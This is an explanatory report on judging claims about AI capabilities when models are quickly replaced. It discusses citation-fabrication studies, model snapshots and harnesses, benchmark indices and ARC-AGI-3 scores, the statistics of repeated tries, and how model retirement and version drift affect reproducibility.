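# Judging claims about what AI systems can do when the systems are soon replaced

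## What a capability claim is and what it means to reproduce one

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a task, cannot do it, or does it to some measured degree. Such claims usually rest on a test of one version of one product, and companies change or replace these products within months. Someone who reads the claim later may be using a different system, often under the same name.

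A well-known example is Walters and Wilder's (2023) study of invented references, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In the first week of April 2023, they had the two models then offered in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, each write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics. The models were GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. Walters and Wilder then searched library catalogues, publishers' websites and Google Scholar for every work cited. GPT-3.5 cited 222 works, 55% of which did not exist. GPT-4 cited 414, 18% of which did not exist.

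The short version of this result, that ChatGPT makes up more than half of its citations, was therefore wrong about one of the two models on the day of the test. Pooling all 636 citations gives a rate of about 31%, which matches neither model's rate. GPT-3.5 was also already *superseded*, meaning a newer public model of the same family existed, though the old one still ran. In August 2023 GPT-3.5 was still the free version, while GPT-4 cost 20 dollars a month, so the right figure for a user depended on whether they paid.

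Whether a claim was true of the system the researchers tested is a separate question from whether it is true of the systems people use now. The 55% figure can be correct about GPT-3.5 in April 2023 and still be a poor guide to any chatbot since. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test built on orthopaedic guidelines, found that a later ChatGPT invented about 7% of its references, though under different conditions. Someone who asks today's ChatGPT for a bibliography and finds every title in a catalogue would be mistaken to conclude that Walters and Wilder got it wrong, because their figure describes GPT-3.5. A teacher who still quotes 55% as a fact about chatbots makes the reverse mistake of applying a GPT-3.5 result to later systems.

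### The system and the test

A *language model* is a program that assigns probabilities to the words that could come next in a text and writes by repeatedly picking a likely one. Researchers disagree on what makes a language model "large". Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, propose three criteria: the model can generate text, it was trained on at least a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and people reuse it for tasks other than the one it was trained on.

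A *snapshot* is one fixed, dated version of a model, and a product name can cover several snapshots. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts three snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4o, dated May, August and November 2024, and warns that the version the name "GPT-4o" refers to may change with each release. A claim about "GPT-4o" that gives no snapshot date could refer to any of the three.

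Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through its provider's service. They cannot see what happens between the text they enter and the text they get back, where the provider may add its own instructions, filter the answer, or let the model search the web. Michaelov and colleagues therefore argue that nobody outside can tell how much of the behaviour comes from the language model and how much from the rest of the system. ChatGPT in a browser is a closed model in this sense, so a claim about it is strictly a claim about the whole product.

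An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) can be downloaded by anyone. Outsiders can keep a copy and run it on their own machines for as long as they like. A closed model is *retired* when its provider withdraws it and outsiders can no longer run it. A model can be superseded without being retired, and may stay available for years.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that testers can give different models the same test. Walters and Wilder's 42 topics amount to a small one. The *harness* is everything the tester sets up around the model: the prompts, any tools, the time limits and the scoring code. In the citation study, this was a fixed request for a paper of about 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources, a new conversation for each topic, the prompt "Please continue" whenever the text broke off, and a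 rule for deciding which citations counted as real.

That last rule can change the result considerably. Walters and Wilder accepted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for its title and authors, and they recorded a wrong date or journal name as an error in a real citation. Of the real works cited, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained such an error. If they had failed every citation with a substantive mistake, about 74% of GPT-3.5's citations and 38% of GPT-4's would have failed. Neither rule is wrong, but they measure different things. The wording of the prompt is also part of the harness and can change a result. In studies of models up to GPT-4, Rogers and Luccioni found repeated reports that small changes of phrasing, which a person would hardly notice, led to very different output.

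*Elicitation* is the effort a tester puts into getting a model's best performance, such as trying better prompts, allowing several attempts, or giving the model more room to reason before it answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has separate entries for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with no reasoning allowed, with reasoning budgets of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 tokens, and at the maximum setting. Walters and Wilder did little elicitation, which was reasonable for their purpose. They took the first bibliography that came back, much as a student in a hurry would. Their figure describes ordinary use, so it doesn't show how well GPT-3.5 could have done with more help.

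### Three ways to repeat a test

Scientists use "reproduce" and "replicate" in conflicting senses. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine tried to standardize the terms in their 2019 report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data with the same methods, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each with its own data. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computer science, used the two words the other way round until 2020.

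The Academies' two terms are hard to apply to tests of language models, because the data in such a test are the text the model wrote. Walters and Wilder published all 84 texts along with their data file, so anyone can look up the 636 citations again. The Academies would call that a reproduction, and it can be done without the model. Sending the same 42 prompts to the same model is different because it produces new text, which will probably differ from the old. The rest of this report uses the terms as follows.

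*Reproduction* means running the same test on the same system again. If the result differs, the cause may be chance, an undocumented detail of the harness, or an error in the original work.

*Replication* means testing the same claim about the same system with new data or a new setup. A different result here may also mean the original finding held only for the topics or prompts tested.

A *retest on a successor* repeats the original test on a newer model. It can show whether the finding still holds, but it cannot show whether the finding was true of the original model, because the newer model is a different system.

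The citation study contained two of these. Its GPT-4 half was a retest on a successor, and its GPT-3.5 half was in effect a replication, since Walters and Wilder list six earlier studies of the same problem. Across those six, 51% of 732 citations were invented, close to the 55% that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5. But only three of the six are labelled GPT-3.5, and their rates were 47%, 69% and 94%, the last from just 18 citations in geography. Two more are labelled "3", and the remaining one "4?". If that study used GPT-4, its 58% doesn't support a claim about GPT-3.5, and it is far above the 18% that Walters and Wilder measured for GPT-4. The evidence that GPT-3.5 often invented references is still good, because every study with that label found a high rate, but the evidence for any exact rate is much weaker.

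The GPT-3.5 half is harder to reproduce because the model was closed, though the prompts are public. Michaelov and colleagues report that the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, which another team had compared, are no longer available.

### How quickly one model replaces another

Measuring the pace of replacement requires a test that works for both old and new models, and a single benchmark seldom does. Models from 2023 all score close to zero on a test hard enough to challenge a 2026 model, and the newer models all score close to 100% on a test that suited the older ones. To address this, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model.

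The method comes from school examinations, where the problem is to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets it out. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which fixes how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. The expected score is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a stronger model more and a weaker one less. Epoch AI uses two benchmarks as an illustration, ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems). Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML one of 0.08. If one model has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%, and another has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, the formula gives the first a capability of 140 and the second 150, though they have no test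 in common.

This works only if the difficulties and slopes are known. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a statistical procedure can estimate the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best fit all the scores together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes this as stitching benchmarks together. The calculation uses no release dates or figures for computing power, so the index's steady rise over time is not built into the method. Epoch AI requires at least four usable scores before it rates a model. It set the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so the units are arbitrary and only differences between models are meaningful.

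By this measure, GPT-4 led the field for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 further leaders up to June 2026. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead among them, at 98 days, and the median was about seven weeks. Walters and Wilder published their paper five months after their test, which is quick for a journal. At the median rate, the top model changes about three times in five months.

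The exact lengths deserve some caution because Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a change at the top. In a later table, Epoch AI gives Claude 3 Opus 126.5 and GPT-4 126.2, with a 90% range for GPT-4 of about 121 to 130, so the two are effectively tied. The first model whose whole range lies above GPT-4's is OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, a year and a half after GPT-4 came out. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds data and recalculates. GPT-5.5 Pro was narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5 in the data used to count leads, but narrowly behind it in the later table.

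None of this makes the turnover slow. On 23 October 2026 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing first place. In November two other models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were on top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The index cannot settle a claim about a particular task. It measures general capability, and Epoch AI concedes that it overrates models that developers have tuned to do well on popular benchmarks. Hong gave the two November leaders and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In Epoch AI's table, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 113 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162. That is a strong reason to retest any finding about GPT-3.5, including that it invents references, but researchers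 cannot infer the result from the gap alone.

Someone judging a capability claim should first work out exactly what it asserts, and about which snapshot and harness. If that system still runs, they should then repeat the test. If it does not, they may still be able to check the output it left behind. Next they should consider the source, especially when a company is describing its own model, and then decide how far to believe the claim if no test is possible. They should consider last whether the claim holds for current systems, because an old result that was never sound is not evidence about new models.

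## Working out exactly what has been claimed

OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 post announcing the model, that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. A reader might conclude that Astra has won such games, that it wins nearly all of them, that it plays them better than other models, or that it works out new rules much as a person does. The score is strong evidence for some of these conclusions and very weak evidence for others.

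### Five kinds of claim

An *existence claim* is a claim that a system did something at least once. One genuine case is enough to establish it, ideally one that other people can inspect.

A *rate claim* is about how often a system succeeds under stated conditions. It needs a defined set of tasks, a scoring rule, and a count of every attempt, including failures. Even a careful rate claim applies to a narrow range of tasks. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. The model will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set correctly. But real security work isn't drawn from a question set, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may do much better there than the test suggests; it may also do much worse.

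A *comparison claim* ranks a system against other systems or people. It needs a rate for each side under the same conditions. An ARC-AGI-3 score already contains a comparison with people. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means completing every level of every game in no more moves than a human baseline. ARC Prize, which built the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that about 500 members of the public played the games, and that the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so a model that matches the baseline has matched the typical finisher, which is probably harder than matching the typical player.

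An *inability claim* is a claim that a system cannot do something. Testers can observe only failures, not the inability itself, so supporting the claim requires many failures, across varied prompts and settings, in tests by someone trying hard to get the system to succeed.

A *mechanism claim* is about how or why a system does what it does. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, and prints some of the notes Astra wrote while playing, such as a line giving the player's coordinates and the direction it faced. These notes are enough to establish that Astra wrote them, which is an existence claim. To support the mechanism claim that Astra won because of the notes, someone would have to remove or alter them and see whether the score fell.

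The same data can support a rate claim and refute an inability claim. Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works GPT-3.5 cited did not exist. The other 45% were real, which refutes the claim that "ChatGPT cannot produce a real reference."

### What a closed model can support

Michaelov and colleagues sort research aims in a similar way and ask, for each, whether a closed model is good enough or whether the researcher needs an open-weight one. Their answers, slightly reworded, are these:

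| What the researcher wants | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a system can do the task | Yes | Yes |
| Candidate solutions that someone can verify | Yes | Yes |
| An evaluation of how a model behaves | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| A comparison between models | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed and the model can be told apart from the rest of the product | Yes |
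| An explanation drawn from behaviour | Only in principle, if the provider also gives more information than the output text | Yes |
| An explanation drawn from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may need the training data or code |

The claims in the first two rows are easy to support for closed models because nobody has to run the system again. If a chatbot writes a correct mathematical proof, the proof stays correct after the company withdraws the chatbot. Michaelov and colleagues also accept a closed model's high score as evidence that some system can reach that level, and as a provisional target for more open models. A single documented case of harm, such as a product misleading its users, may also be reason enough to act.

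They know of no provider that lets users choose an exact version, commits to keeping old versions available, and gives assurances that it will do both. They therefore conclude that findings about a closed model apply reliably only to the particular runs the researchers made.

The condition about telling the model apart from the product concerns what Michaelov and colleagues call the *credit assignment problem*. An outsider cannot tell whether a success or failure came from the language model or the software around it. Besides the hidden instructions, web searches and filters already mentioned, that software may search a store of documents, retrieve the user's earlier conversations, or pass a sum to a calculator. Michaelov and colleagues cite Schick and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that a system with access to a calculator did better at arithmetic than its language model did alone. The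 method of picking each word from the model's list of probabilities also affects the text, and providers generally don't disclose which method they use.

Suppose a later version of ChatGPT invents far fewer references. The language model may have improved, or the product may now look up each title before printing it. The difference need not matter to a student who wants a usable bibliography, but a researcher who wants to say that language models have become more truthful needs to know which happened, and can't tell from the bibliography alone. Michaelov and colleagues accept that if versions stayed fixed, researchers could evaluate and compare closed products as a whole, without inferring why one did better. With an open-weight model, researchers can run the language model by itself.

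Closed services also withhold the probabilities a model gives to possible words, which bear on claims of inability. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a story in which Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher who has the probabilities can check whether the model gives a higher one to "leaves", which is unlikely but would work, than to "water", which would not. Someone who sees only the printed word cannot check this, and a model that prints a wrong answer may have given the right one almost as high a probability.

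### Why a success counts for more than a failure

In 2020 Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who had spent a week experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3, wrote that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Sampling here means having the model generate answers. Gwern argued that a model can fail for reasons that have little to do with what it knows, such as a badly written prompt, too few examples, or unsuitable settings, and that many published failures of GPT-3 were really the fault of the people testing it. Gwern compared this to giving a child an IQ test, which the child could easily fail on purpose but would struggle to ace by accident. One should ask whether any prompt works, and a single failed prompt hardly answers that. On a benchmark called Word in Context, GPT-3 scored below chance in the paper that introduced it, but later scored above 70% with better prompts.

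Barnett and Thiergart make the same argument in terms of bounds. A success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but no amount of testing sets an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers have got the best out of the system. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model that exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of programming flaw, in the security benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime later put the same model in a different harness, where it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and all of them with several attempts.

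In a more recent case, the public leaderboard for one ARC-AGI-3 game showed no leading model getting past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once two settings were on. One preserved the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other condensed the older parts of a long session. "No leading model gets past level one" was an accurate summary of the leaderboard but a false claim about what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

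Gwern's standard becomes too generous if people apply it without limits. A prompt can be so detailed that it contains the answer, and then any success is mostly the prompt writer's. Also, not everyone needs to know the most that a model could do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an assessment of human misuse only has to cover what people can get out of a system. Similarly, a teacher deciding whether to trust a chatbot's references has good reason not to if it repeatedly fails with ordinary prompts. The teacher should say that it "fails when students ask in the usual way" rather than that it "cannot" do the task.

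### When a success misleads

Barnett and Thiergart write that a completed task conclusively establishes the capability. That is too strong unless several other explanations have been ruled out.

Luck is the simplest way a system can succeed without having the claimed ability. A system that guesses at a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so one correct answer is weak evidence of ability. Guessing would get ten such questions all right less than once in a million attempts. On an open-ended task, such as writing a long computer program that has to run, luck is seldom a serious concern, even with a single success.

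A model may also have seen the answer in training. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security and found this risk, which they call data leakage, in more than a fifth of them. To measure its effect, they included 20% of the test data in a model's additional training, and the model's score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Where providers don't disclose their training data, outsiders usually cannot prove that leakage occurred. Evertz and colleagues treat it as likely if the test was online before the model's training data ended, which anyone can check. A memorised answer is still correct, so the existence claim about that question stands, but the answer is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new question of the same kind.

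Human help is harder to spot. Gwern thought GPT-3's poems were so much better than GPT-2's that making a comparable collection with the older model would have taken months of reading, and probably some secret splicing of samples. Someone who saw only the finished poems could not tell whether they came from a strong model or from a weaker one with a patient editor. The person making the claim therefore has to describe what people did, including whether they rewrote prompts after a bad answer.

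A related problem is that people make many tries and show the best, which Gwern was open about doing. With the largest version of GPT-2, Gwern read 50 to 100 poems to find one worth showing. With GPT-3 it took about five, and sometimes three. Benchmark scores can involve selection too. Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema, in which a model writes out each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. It scored about 99% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 using two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the higher score counted. Zeng and colleagues state this rule plainly, but the 99% is not the score of either model alone, and keeping the better of two tries raises a score even if nothing else changes. A player with a 50% chance of winning each try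 has a 75% chance of winning at least one of two.

### How many tries, and what they show

Suppose a system succeeds on 2% of tries, roughly the rate at which Gwern found a GPT-2 poem worth keeping. Each try fails with probability 0.98. If the tries are independent, 100 of them all fail with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.13. The chance of at least one success is therefore

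1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

If a system succeeds at a task 2% of the time, someone who makes 100 tries and publishes only the best has an 87% chance of having a success to show. The claim "it can do this" would be true, but most readers would badly overestimate how often it does. Whether a 2% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can recognise the successes. The failures waste only computing time if a program can check each answer, but the system is probably worthless if a doctor has to check each one.

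Now suppose a tester makes 50 tries and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^50. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 6%, because with any higher rate the tester would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives a good approximation of this limit. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and no number of failures gets it to zero.

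A system that succeeds at a task 2% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. One tester could easily report that it can do the task and another that it cannot, and both would be honest.

The 6% limit applies only to the prompt and harness in the test. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% came from a new harness, and no number of repeats in the old one would have predicted it. The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, which they may not be. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At zero, the model always takes the most likely next word, so 50 failures on the same question are no more evidence than one. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion, pointed out that GPT-3 at this setting would repeat the same wrong answer even on questions where a different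 way of choosing among its answers would nearly always give the right one.

### One name, two scores

A claim may name the exact model but leave out the harness, the software used to run the model on the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, using a harness that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. It scored 70.3% in ARC Prize's standard harness, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long sessions. The gap was even larger for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5% in the adapter and 49.8% in the standard harness.

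Scores also depend on how much reasoning the model does. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The scores ran from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness. The 17.5% came at low effort and was below the 35.2% that Astra scored with no reasoning. OpenAI's announcement gave the highest of these 12 scores.

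The choice of harness can even reverse a ranking. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, nearly 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The general results table on ARC Prize's website puts GPT-6.2 ahead, at 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.72%, and does not name the harness. The figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, so the table probably shows each recent model's better result. The same column lists GPT-5.6, from July 2026, at 7.78%, a score from the official harness of the time. The column therefore shows a jump from about 8% to nearly 100% in two months, but the harness changed along with the model.

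OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which kind of test is right. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark never measures a model alone, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes for fair comparisons. Both positions are reasonable because the two scores serve different purposes. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own features should look at the adapter score, while someone comparing models under identical conditions needs the standard one. Comparing one company's adapter score with another's standard score helps neither of them.

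The evidence does not support the mechanism claim in the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, because the newer model also contributed a great deal. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with the adapter. OpenAI's two settings, which do much the same job as the adapter, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Sol had scored 7.78% on ARC Prize's unpublished semi-private games and 13.33% on the public ones, so tripling gives about 40% at most. However, Zeng and colleagues got GPT-5.6 Sol to 95.35% on the public games with their more elaborate harness, again replaying the weaker games and keeping the higher score. How much a harness adds depends on the model inside it, and there may be no fixed share of the score that can be credited to either.

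### From a headline to a testable sentence

A headline writer could easily shorten OpenAI's announcement to "AI can master games it has never seen". Nobody could test that as it stands. "AI" has to become GPT-6 Astra, since most models in ARC Prize's table score far lower, although research papers often make the same leap from one model to all of them. "Can" could mean once or nearly always, so it needs a rate. "Master" needs a scoring rule, and "games it has never seen" has to become the particular games in the test. The sentence also needs a date, because GPT-6.2 Astra superseded GPT-6 Astra within three months, and it needs the harness, without which the score could be 62.7% or 99.9%. A dated snapshot and the number of runs would make it better still. A version that someone could test reads:

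*In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort and in ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, scored 99.9% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3, where 100% means completing every level in no more moves than the median person who finished it; in the standard harness at the same effort, it scored 54.8%.*

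## Running the test again: missing models, changed models and chance

Nobody can repeat Walters and Wilder's citation test through OpenAI's standard service any more. According to endoflife.date, an independent website that tracks when software loses support, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 both ended on 23 October 2026. Anyone rerunning an old test therefore first has to check whether the model still exists. If it does, its name may now refer to a different version, and even an unchanged model seldom gets exactly the same score twice.

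### When the model is gone

An early case was Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote code. Nearly a hundred papers had relied on it by March 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model, according to *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026).

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured the problem across biomedical research. They used a language model to identify the AI models used in each paper from the abstracts of biomedical papers published from 2022 to March 2026, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. This gave 8,931 uses of models in 5,242 papers, counting a paper that used two models as two uses. In about 42% of uses, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within the next two years.

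Only 2.9% of uses involved a model that was no longer available when the paper was published, so a sceptical reader could nearly always have rerun the test then. Where a model had a retirement date, the median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days, or about a year and a half. Readers had much less time with some models. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after that.

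Wolfrath and colleagues collected their retirement dates in July 2026, before many of the models had been retired. On 23 October OpenAI shut down GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and o1, which account for about 3,900 of the 8,931 uses, or 44%. That share includes papers of any age, so it isn't an update of the 42%. GPT-5 is due to follow on 11 December.

The 42% is also out of date, because Wolfrath and colleagues listed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date. In October OpenAI announced that it would shut both down on 14 January 2027. The two models account for another 1,426 uses. If all of those papers had appeared within two years of the shutdown, the share would rise to about 58%. Some appeared earlier, so the true figure is between 42% and 58%.

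The count leaves out papers whose abstracts say only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because those names have no single retirement date. Nobody can rerun those studies exactly either, unless the full text gives the version.

A model can also disappear from one service while remaining on another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API, which other software uses to send requests to a model (OpenAI, 2026). From then on, researchers could still test GPT-4o through the API, but they could no longer test claims about how it worked in ChatGPT, with OpenAI's own instructions and tools.

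Models sometimes become unavailable much faster than in Wolfrath and colleagues' data. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested whether models would list the same parts of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions, each time they were asked. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available, including four of the eight in its main ranking.

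All fifteen were on a single commercial service that hosts open models, so this record doesn't give a rate for the industry. It also overstates the loss. Sarkar writes that neither the author nor a reviewer can query Google's Gemma 3 12B, which came second in the ranking, but anyone with a suitable machine can still download and run it. Nobody can get back that host's version, with whatever settings and software it used.

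One of Sarkar's own findings shows why retiring a model is especially bad for claims that it can't do something. An earlier version of the study called the models of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, "structurally inaccessible". Sarkar later noticed that the testing software recorded any answer that took more than 60 seconds as a failed connection, which may be why DeepSeek V3.1 had returned nothing in 27 recorded attempts. A longer time limit would probably have settled the matter, but the host had withdrawn the model, so Sarkar dropped the claim. A rate measured on a withdrawn model is still a record of what happened, but an inability claim depends on whether a better attempt would have succeeded.

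The missing model may be part of the test harness rather than the system being tested. Many testers use one language model to grade another's answers, and the grading model can be withdrawn too. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, tried to reproduce three benchmarks of chatbots that offer mental health support. The original graders for one benchmark were no longer available, so they replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new graders gave the same answers lower scores on nearly every measure, with some of the largest drops in empathy and active listening. Someone who compared a chatbot's old score with a new one could easily conclude that its answers had become less empathetic, when only the grader had changed. GPT-4.1 is also due to be shut down in January.

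Missing models are only one of many reasons that reruns fail. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 86 articles from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 65 used OpenAI's models, 18 of the 65 came with code and data that looked usable, and only five of the 18 could be run. Angermeir and colleagues repeated these five studies, or parts of them, up to 30 times each, with a limit of about 500 dollars per study. They counted an original figure as reproduced if it fell within the middle 95% of their own results. They partly reproduced two of the studies and could not reproduce the other three.

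Among the 18 articles, missing files affected six, conflicts between software versions six, faulty code five and withdrawn models five, so problems with old code were at least as common as loss of access to old models.

The reruns of the five studies are weaker evidence against the original results than they first appear. One article reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of its Python programs into other languages. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated the test 15 times, the figure was between about 46% and 56%, a gap far too large for chance. But the article didn't specify which snapshot of GPT-4 it had used, so they had to choose one, and used the version from June 2023. In four of the five studies, either the original gave no exact version or the rerun used a later one, so those four reruns may have tested a different model. The fifth, on software that sorts computer logs, came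 closest to the original, with 25 of 32 results in range and most of the others just outside it.

### When the name stays and the model changes

Users were already complaining that GPT-4 had got worse when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, came out in July 2023. The paper compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that OpenAI had damaged the model.

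Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied within days. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried numbers that were not, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", whatever the number. Because the test used only primes, this change looked like a collapse in accuracy. The fall in working code also came from a change in how the model answered. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running as printed, and the test did not check whether the code inside was correct.

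Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do given the right prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. A little extra training can change behaviour a lot while barely changing capability. A change in behaviour is a real loss for someone whose software depends on a prompt, as Narayanan and Kapoor accepted, but it does not show that the model can no longer do the task.

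Their reply did not explain everything, because GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51% when Chen, Zaharia and Zou used a mixture of prime and composite numbers for the journal version of the study. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an even mixture, so the June version seems to have mostly given one answer regardless of the number, but the March version must have told many of the numbers apart. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. A better prompt might have restored the old accuracy, but nobody can now test this, at least through the standard API, because OpenAI shut down the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and the June version in October.

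Developers can avoid this problem by requesting a dated snapshot instead of an *alias*, an undated name that points to whichever snapshot the provider chooses. But providers' notices sometimes mix the two. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that the company's list of models due for shutdown included the alias "gpt-4-turbo" but not the April 2024 snapshot behind it, which left developers to guess whether the snapshot would be shut down too.

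In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026) repeated another team's test of GPT-4 using the same snapshot of the model, from June 2023. The model had to search 142 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) for nine types of security flaw. Both teams used the same prompts and settings and ran the test five times.

The averages over the nine types of flaw were nearly the same in both studies. The model found 88% of the flaws in the original study and 90% in the rerun, while 23% and 24% of its warnings were correct. Results for individual types changed much more. For front running, the share of flaws found fell from 70% to 50%. For unchecked calls, the model raised false alarms on 32% of the contracts without that flaw in the original study and on 58% in the rerun. Iuliano and colleagues suggest that the causes could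 include chance, undisclosed changes by OpenAI, or details missing from the original description, but they could not tell which. The original study's main conclusion, that GPT-4 catches most flaws but raises many false alarms, held up in the rerun, but its figures for particular types of flaw are much less reliable.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for subtler changes in the performance of a single snapshot. From August to October 2025, they sent the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice question about batteries and light bulbs ten times every three hours. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score neither rose nor fell systematically over the three months. This is reassuring for anyone who relies on a dated snapshot, though the study tested only one question.

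Tschisgale and Wulff also report that performance varied in daily and weekly cycles. These cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation between the averages of ten answers and could move the score by up to 14 points out of 100. The researchers suggest that providers may take shortcuts when their servers are busy, but they did not test this.

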